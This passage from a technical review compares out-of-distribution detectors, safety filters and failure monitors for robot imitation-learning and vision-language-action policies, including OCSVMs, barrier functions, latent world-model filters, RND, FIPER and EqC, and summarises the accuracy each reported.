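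They also propose ending a run when the robot visits a state more often than the expert did. This would catch a robot that stays at its starting position forever, and it wouldn't require a separate set for each time step.

### Learning how to recover

DFR computes each recovery direction from scratch, but a policy could instead learn from examples of recovery. *PGDG* (2026) generates such examples for two-armed robots by constructing trajectories that lead back to the expert's, and it uses a physics check to reject impossible ones. *GUARD* (2026) cites two earlier papers on recovering from unfamiliar states, Reichlin et al. (2022) and Gao et al. (2025). Learning from recovery examples would suit the cylinder task, where the arm may have to move around to the other side of the cylinder to get it back on course. A greedy search is unlikely to find that manoeuvre, because g may fall before it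 rises.

### Adjusting actions before the boundary

DFR switches abruptly between two policies. A barrier function instead makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the robot from crossing the boundary. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a network B that is positive at demonstration states and negative elsewhere. They also learn a model of the robot's motion, which predicts the rate at which B will change under any action u. At every step, the filter solves

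minimise ‖u − û‖²  subject to  dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(B) = 2B and B = 0.2, for example, B may fall by at most 0.4 per second. At B = 0.1 the limit is 0.2 per second, and at the boundary B may not fall at all. The robot can therefore approach the boundary but must slow down as it does.

This takes account of whether a safe action exists, which g does not. A car may be in a familiar place but moving too fast to avoid the wall, and an OCSVM can accept that state if its features don't separate it from the demonstrations. Castañeda and colleagues train B so that the expert's actions satisfy the constraint at the demonstration states. They need no recorded failures. They generate negative examples by picking actions that are unlikely under a cloned policy and using the motion model to predict the state each one leads to after one step.

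They tested the filter in two simulations with camera images as input. In the first, a round robot had to reach a goal in a room with an obstacle in the middle. The filter cut the share of time it spent in collision or outside the room from 46.72% to 0.28%. In the second, a car drove around a corridor, and the filter cut the share of time it spent touching a wall from 81.00% to 1.56%. The unfiltered controllers had no means of avoiding anything (the car drove straight ahead at a constant speed), so these reductions aren't comparable with DFR's.

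A filter that rejected any action unlike the expert's is a more informative comparison. At its strictest setting, this filter reduced the two figures to 2.48% and 8.78%, but it changed the actions considerably more. Predicting where an action leads therefore seems to have helped. The method has no formal guarantee, because training enforces the conditions only at sampled states.

### Filters that predict failure

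By 2025, researchers were also building filters that look many steps ahead. These use a world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers z, called a latent state, and predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative for failures. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a latent state is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on, so a negative V means that it can't avoid failure. Before each action, the filter predicts z′. If V(z′) is too low, a fallback policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, acts instead.

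A world model can make absurd predictions far from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a model predicting that a simulated car will drive into a forbidden region and reappear somewhere safe. They therefore train several predictors and count a transition as a failure if the predictors disagree too much. The fallback policy then avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

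Checking only the predicted state would miss many of these cases, because the model tends to make unfamiliar situations look familiar. In a test with a simulated car, a filter based on the density of latent states recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and a filter based on disagreement between predictors recognised 95%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

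| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and predictor disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total predicted variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter trained only on successes is closest to one-class support estimation, and it prevented about a third of the failures. Adding failure data and predictor disagreement mostly turned the remaining failures into unfinished runs and barely changed the success rate. The last filter had the fewest failures but was too cautious to be very useful, because it also treated ordinary randomness in the task as a danger.

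These filters lack the main practical advantage of an OCSVM, which is that it needs only expert states. The world model here was trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe runs. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it, much as DFR's proof does.

Two papers deal with errors in the learned model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic model can delay an intervention until it is too late. Its filter compares past predictions with what happened, uses the errors to build a set of plausible latent states, and acts on the lowest safety value in that set. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines cases where a safe state and an unsafe state share a latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate encoder trained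 only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and unsafe states, blocked the fewest safe actions, and reached the most goals.

### When moving the robot doesn't help

Steering works only if some movement can make the situation familiar again. If the demonstrations contained only pens and markers and the robot finds a pencil, a camera-based detector may reject the scene wherever the arm goes, in which case DFR's search would fail.

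*Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) changes the policy's input instead. An expert tells the robot what corresponds to what, such as "match pencils with pens". The robot searches the demonstrations for moments when its arm was in a similar position and a pen was where the pencil is now. It then averages the policy's internal features for the best matches and uses the average in place of the current scene's features. If the matching demonstrations suggest several different actions, the robot asks the expert for a more precise description.

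*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) works without an expert at run time. It learns the region that the policy's internal features occupy during demonstrations, and moves the current features towards that region before the policy's remaining layers choose an action.

Both methods make the policy's input look familiar but leave the physical scene unchanged. That is reasonable if the pencil can be handled like a pen. But a monitor that checked only the adjusted features would no longer detect anything unusual, so g should still use the original features. Gupta and colleagues limit their method to new objects and background colours in a workspace whose geometry matches the demonstrations.

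## Newer detectors, and alarms that do not match failures

The 2018 classifier for the cylinder task used 16 well-chosen numbers. Many current policies work from camera images, and most recent detectors use features learned by a neural network. These detectors still measure how unfamiliar a situation is, not how likely the robot is to fail.

### Why a Gaussian kernel does badly on raw images

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and the cylinder covers a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that differs from the table by 0.5 in every colour channel. Moving the cylinder somewhere else changes 400 pixels where it was and 400 where it is now, or 2,400 numbers in all, so the squared distance between the two images is 2,400 × 0.5² = 600. If the cylinder stays still but a lamp brightens every pixel by 0.1, the squared distance is 150,528 × 0.1² ≈ 1,505,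 about two and a half times as large.

With σ² = 1,505, the similarity to the original is 0.61 for the brighter image and 0.82 for the image with the moved cylinder. A kernel wide enough to tolerate the extra light from the lamp is therefore barely sensitive to the cylinder's position. SHIV's driving experiment did use 27,926 image features, but it ran in a simulator, where daylight changes only if someone programs it to.

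Pixel distance also stops growing once the cylinder has moved by its own width, because the old and new patches no longer overlap. Moving it another 100 pixels leaves the distance at 600, so the decision value could not show the cylinder gradually approaching a forbidden zone.

### The same kernel on learned features

A policy that works from images already contains an encoder, the part of the network that compresses each image into a shorter list of features. Xu and colleagues combined these features with the robot's own readings, which gave between 274 and 6,732 numbers per state, depending on the task. Fitting an OCSVM to such a list requires no change to the method. For n standardised features, scikit-learn's default width, σ = √(n/2), would be about 12 for 274 features and 58 for 6,732.

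Römer and colleagues argue that unusual values in the policy's own features are better signs of failure than unusual pixels, because the policy bases its actions on those features. For example, a lamp in the camera's view cannot affect what the robot does if it leaves the features unchanged.

The same property can also make the classifier miss a hazard. Training shapes the encoder to copy the expert's actions, so the encoder may discard anything that never affected those actions. If no demonstration had a hand on the table, the features might hardly change when a hand appears. Retraining the policy also changes the encoder, so the classifier then needs refitting.

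### Distances to a centre

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed feature map of SVDD with a neural network φ. Training moves the outputs for the demonstration states towards a fixed point c by minimising

(1/m) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖², plus a penalty on large network weights

Deep SVDD scores a new state x by ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance between the network's output φ(x) and a centre c. Ordinary SVDD also measures a distance to a centre, and with a Gaussian kernel it is equivalent to g. Deep SVDD has no kernel width to choose, but the network could reach a perfect training score by mapping every input to c, which would make the alarm useless. Designers usually prevent this by removing the constant terms from the network's layers and choosing a nonzero c.

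Xu and colleagues included a simpler distance score, PCA with k-means. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the demonstration features vary most, and k-means then divides the states into 64 clusters. The score is the distance from a new state to the nearest cluster centre. Far from the data, the logarithm of the OCSVM's kernel sum measures something similar, with support vectors instead of the 64 centres. The k-means score keeps growing with distance, whereas g levels off at −ρ. However, the k-means score misses changes along directions that PCA discarded.

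A Mahalanobis distance uses one centre and allows for how the features vary together. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, apply it to vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and return actions. They record a policy's internal features z during demonstrations or successful runs, then compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The score is

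U(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ keeps the inverse stable. If the features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance to the mean after dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

States with equal scores form an ellipsoid, so the method resembles an OCSVM with a very wide kernel, whose boundary is a sphere. It also shares that classifier's weakness. The mean of two routes around an obstacle may lie inside the obstacle, and the score there is zero, so no threshold can reject that point and accept both routes. A policy's internal features may arrange the routes differently from their positions on the table, so this is a risk to check for and may not occur.

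### Prediction errors and densities

Random network distillation (RND) uses the difference between two networks' outputs as its score, instead of a distance. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network is trained to reproduce the target's output on familiar data. The difference tends to be large where there was no training data, because the predictor was not trained to match the target there.

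Xu and colleagues gave both networks the observation and the planned actions, and trained the predictor on demonstrations. Römer and colleagues used only the observation features and trained the predictor on successful policy runs. RND needs no failure data, like an OCSVM, but its score has no known slope or guaranteed distance to a boundary, as g does. The two networks' outputs can also match by chance on an unfamiliar input.

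The most successful score in FAIL-Detect comes from flow matching, a way of training a network to turn data into random noise or the reverse:

1. Take the features x of a demonstration state and a random vector z from a standard normal distribution.
2. Mix them to get x + s(z − x), where s is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Train a network f to predict the direction z − x from the mixture and s.
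4. At run time, compute ẑ = x + f(x, 0) and use ‖ẑ‖² as the score.

Xu and colleagues reason that an unusually large ẑ indicates an unfamiliar state because the network turns familiar features into something like ordinary noise.

This explanation does not quite fit the one-step calculation. At s = 0 the mixture is x, which carries no information about z. Since the noise has mean zero, the best prediction of z − x is −x, and a perfectly trained network would give ẑ = 0 for every familiar state. The score can still be a good alarm, but it would then measure how far the network's output is from −x, which makes it more like RND's prediction error than a density.

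A related score in the same comparison uses the network to calculate the density of x itself, which requires an integral that is hard to estimate accurately when there are many features. Rolland and colleagues also warn that such models often assign higher density to abnormal images than to normal ones.

### What FAIL-Detect compared

Xu and colleagues tested their nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones. The simulated tasks were the square-nut and can tasks, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame. On hardware, a two-armed robot folded a towel in one task and, in the other, stood up a fallen cup and wiped the spill.

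For policies trained with flow matching, each simulated task had 1,000 test runs in the usual conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved. The slower diffusion policies had 125 and 250 runs, respectively. Tests on the real robot used 20 or 50 runs each.

The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages use the best score in each setting, chosen after seeing the results, so someone who had to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

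| Score | Top three in simulation, out of 16 | Top three on the real robot, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow score | 11 | 9 |
| RND | 10 | 8 |
| STAC | 9 | not tested |
| PCA with k-means | 3 | 7 |
| Expected from a random ranking | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The 16 comparisons combine four tasks, two conditions and two measures of accuracy, so they are not 16 independent tests. PCA with k-means did worse than random ranking in simulation but better than random on the real robot, where there were far fewer runs.

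None of the nine scores was an OCSVM. PCA with k-means is probably the closest, but it keeps only 64 centres, and its weak results in simulation do not show how an OCSVM on the same features would have ranked. The main comparisons by Römer et al., Rolland et al. and Lyu et al. also omit OCSVMs. The ranking of these newer detectors is therefore weak evidence about whether any of them beats a well-tuned OCSVM.

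The flow score did less well in later tests. Römer and colleagues measured an average balanced accuracy of 0.69 for it over five tasks, though this was still the best of the four earlier methods they tried. Rolland and colleagues also ranked it second to their own detector. All these papers report the best overall results for their own method, so a neutral comparison would be useful.

### One detector, four sets of tasks

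Lyu and colleagues' results show how much a detector's accuracy can depend on the task. They ran π₀, a widely used VLA policy, 500 times on each of the four task suites in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They compared their Mahalanobis score with FAIL-Detect and with SAFE, a monitor that learns from labelled successes and failures.

Each number is an AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each pair is for tasks used to fit the detector, and the second is for new tasks.

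| LIBERO suite | Policy's success rate | Mahalanobis score | FAIL-Detect | SAFE, better version on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 56.8% | 0.982 / 0.965 | 0.946 / 0.904 | 0.930 / 0.929 |
| Spatial | 74.0% | 0.555 / 0.581 | 0.543 / 0.549 | 0.551 / 0.509 |
| Goal | 81.8% | 0.687 / 0.599 | 0.644 / 0.497 | 0.513 / 0.630 |
| LIBERO-10 | 43.4% | 0.641 / 0.709 | 0.640 / 0.473 | 0.741 / 0.683 |

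All three detectors were excellent on the Object suite and close to chance on the Spatial suite. The Object results alone would have been very misleading. They also need some caution, because other researchers report a 98.8% success rate for π₀ on the Object suite. Lyu and colleagues carried out only the first action of each plan, which may have produced unusual failures that were easier to detect.

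Lyu and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real robot arm near the edge of its workspace. Without the monitor, the robot's built-in protection stopped the arm in all 20 runs. When the monitor was on, it halted 16 runs before that point, and the other four ended in a protective stop. A support alarm suits this problem well because the arm's states become steadily less like the demonstrated ones as it approaches the danger. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss failures close to the demonstrated states.

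### Harmless surprises and familiar failures

Rolland and colleagues give the example of a fly landing on the table, which makes the scene unfamiliar but does not affect the task. Their recordings include a person walking in the background and loose screws on the work surface. A detector that rejects these scenes is measuring novelty correctly, but an operator would count the alarms as false.

The opposite error is harder to fix. If the gripper closes on the square nut a few millimetres off centre, the image and joint positions may look almost exactly like a demonstration, and g stays positive. The nut then turns and slips out. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the flow score rose sharply at the moment the gripper lost its hold. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to save the grasp.

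More training data might not help if the features leave out contact force. In the same task, one policy failed in at least six ways, including dropping the nut early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted on the rod. Some of these failures probably look unfamiliar to a detector sooner than others.

Detectors can raise false alarms when a change is unfamiliar but harmless. In the real-robot tests with changed towels, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. With a green towel, the policy trained with flow matching still succeeded in 38 of 50 runs (76%), so a detector that flagged every run would have interrupted 38 successful runs to catch 12 failures.

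In some tests, Xu and colleagues set new thresholds using successful runs from the changed setting, and most detectors then did better. But a new threshold cannot separate situations that have the same score, so if a green towel and a dropped towel get the same score, the detector will flag both or neither.

Römer and colleagues tested this distinction more directly by sorting runs into four groups, based on whether the run succeeded and whether the conditions had changed. A score that tracks failure should be higher for failures in ordinary conditions than for successes in changed ones. On average, their RND score did this and separated the two groups better than the flow score or PCA with k-means.

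A detector whose average scores differ between successes and failures may still not be a usable alarm, though. RND on its own had a balanced accuracy of only 0.67. PCA with k-means accepted just 24% of successful runs, even though its two averages were well apart.

### Judging the outcome instead of the scene

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, argue that a monitor should predict whether the policy will fail rather than detect novelty. A capable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene, and stopping it there penalises successful generalisation. It may also fail in an ordinary scene because of a slip, a hidden object or accumulated small errors. They therefore label every run only by its final result.

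Their system, Equilibrium Energy Control (EqC), changes how the policy produces actions. It starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to increase a learned quantity called the energy E, until they form a plan. The demonstrations determine how much energy the policy should gain along the way. The alarm score is the average gap between the expected and actual gains:

U = (1/K) Σₖ | (E(x̂) − E(xₖ))/D − C(τₖ) |

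Here xₖ is the plan after k adjustments, x̂ is the final plan after K adjustments, and D is the squared distance from the starting point to x̂. The term τₖ is the fraction of that path already covered, and C(τₖ) is the energy gain that should remain, per unit of D. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, C is 3.6 at the start and 1.6 halfway. If the actual remaining gains at those points were 3.3 and 1.5, the gaps would be 0.3 and 0.1, and the score would be their average, 0.2. On a real robot, Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 as the alarm threshold, and the score had to exceed it at several planning steps in a row to raise an alarm.

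In simulation, EqC had a higher AUROC than Diff-DAgger, which adds noise to the policy's planned actions and measures the policy's training error on them. EqC scored 0.924, while Diff-DAgger scored 0.843 on the original policy and 0.889 on the policy trained with EqC. At the chosen threshold, EqC caught 77.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.5% of successful runs.

The experiment includes no novelty detector, so it does not really test the argument for EqC. The EqC policy also failed more often in unfamiliar conditions. It succeeded in 94.3% of the original tasks, but in 61.7% when the camera angle changed and 39.0% when the robot started in a different position. The published success rates for all eight conditions imply that a detector that recognised only the condition, and scored each run by that condition's failure rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.73. EqC did much better than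 that, so it must have picked up differences between runs in the same condition, but a good novelty detector might have done so too.

EqC's score still depends on demonstrations. Training makes the energy consistent with the expert's actions, and run outcomes affect only the choice of threshold and the evaluation. EqC differs from a support detector mainly because it checks how the policy arrives at its plan, rather than only where the robot is.

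Labelling runs by outcome also has a weakness, because it counts near misses as successes unless the definition of failure includes them.

### Asking a vision-language model whether it matters

When FIDeL's anomaly detector finds something unusual, a vision-language model (VLM) checks whether it matters. The VLM receives four things:

- a written description of the task
- the matching image from a demonstration
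- the current image
- a heatmap of the regions that differ most

The VLM describes the difference and classifies it as harmless or a failure. It should confirm the alarm for a spilled cup and cancel the alarm for a passer-by.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on BotFails, their own recordings of people remotely operating a robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Some contain harmless oddities and others contain real failures. Before the VLM was applied, FIDeL's anomaly score had an AUROC of 70.5%, compared with 65.2% for the flow score and 49.9% for an autoencoder, which is no better than guessing. These figures measure how well each method detected anything abnormal, including the harmless oddities.

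On recordings of a learned policy soldering, the anomaly score reached 86.7% and the flow score 82.6%. When Rolland and colleagues then relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the unfiltered detector accepted fell by 23%. Adding the VLM recovered much of this loss. The complete system caught 85.8% of failures and accepted 74.8% of everything else. On BotFails, Rolland and colleagues report a gain of 17.38% in failure-detection accuracy over existing systems.

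These percentages are per image. As with g, the false-alarm rate per run could be much higher, so an operator would still need to calibrate on whole runs.

The VLM runs only after the anomaly detector raises an alarm, so it can cancel alarms but can't catch a poor grasp that looks normal to the detector. Rolland and colleagues also found that it sometimes cancelled the alarm for a real failure. Because the VLM needs a lot of computation, a detector that is too sensitive makes the whole system slow.

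### Requiring the policy to be uncertain as well

FIPER, the detector by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with RND, and uncertainty by sampling a batch of plans from the policy and calculating how widely they are scattered.

FIPER measures the scatter of the plans with entropy rather than variance. If the expert sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a good policy may propose both, and the variance would be high even though each plan is fine. To compute the entropy, FIPER divides the range of possible positions at each future time step into bins and counts the plans in each one.

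Suppose ten bins cover the range from −1 to 1. If five plans are at −0.9 and five at 0.9, the variance is 0.81 and the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If there is instead one plan in the middle of each bin, the variance drops to 0.33 but the entropy rises to ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The second case is the more confused one, so entropy ranks the two cases correctly.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 across three simulated and two real tasks. RND alone reached 0.67 and action entropy alone 0.74, so combining them helped. Most of FIPER's advantage over earlier methods came from one real task, folding a rope into a pretzel, where it scored 0.85 and the best earlier method scored 0.67. On two of the simulated tasks, an earlier method was slightly more accurate.

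The way the two signals are combined matters a great deal:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most accurate threshold type | 91% | 65% |
| Both signals, threshold band calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 84% |
| Either signal, most accurate threshold type for the "both" rule | 100% | 5% |

Even the best "both" rule interrupted about a third of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's threshold type and averaging window based on its results across all the test tasks, so every method may do somewhat worse on a new task.

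Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but it cannot catch a failure that the novelty score misses. If the policy confidently pushes the cylinder towards a forbidden zone from a familiar position, both signals may fail to go off. An alarm that responds to either signal could catch more failures, and Römer and colleagues recommend it, with a stricter threshold, where a failure could hurt someone. In their tests, the strictest type of threshold caught 93% of failures and let 43% of successful runs finish without an alarm.

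### Catching failures that look familiar

Sentinel, introduced in 2024, combined STAC's comparison of successive plans with a VLM that checked whether the task was progressing. Either check could raise an alarm. A robot stuck in a familiar position may produce consistent plans, so STAC would miss the failure, but the VLM could detect the lack of progress.

Progress checks usually detect a problem only after it has occurred. Römer and colleagues object to them for this reason and because VLMs are slow. In tests by Rolland and colleagues, Sentinel too often classified the situation as normal. They suggest that it missed failures visible in the images but not in the robot's movements.

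Another option is to train a monitor on failures. It can learn that an ordinary-looking grasp tends to slip, provided the sensors record some difference. SAFE's results in the LIBERO tests show that training on labelled failures does not guarantee an accurate monitor. On the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, SAFE was more accurate than the Mahalanobis score for tasks it had trained on, at 0.741 against 0.641, but less accurate for new ones. On the Spatial suite, SAFE was barely better than guessing.

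In these experiments, the options had different requirements beyond the demonstrations and the basic novelty detector:

| Monitor | Extra data | Extra computing during a run | Could it catch a failure that looks familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's filter | A written description of the task | A VLM with about 7 billion parameters after each anomaly | No |
| FIPER | 50 successful policy runs in simulation, or 10 on a real robot | A batch of plans at every planning step | No, if it requires both signals |
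| Sentinel | Successful policy runs to set STAC's threshold | A batch of plans (256 in FAIL-Detect's version of STAC) and a VLM | Yes, if the plans become inconsistent or progress stops |
| EqC | 1,203 labelled runs to set the threshold, and a policy trained to use energy | Planning took 544 milliseconds instead of 432 in a real-robot test | Yes, if the planning process looks unusual |
| SAFE | Labelled successes and failures, about 175 training runs per LIBERO suite | A small network that reads the policy's features | Yes, if similar failures were in the training data |
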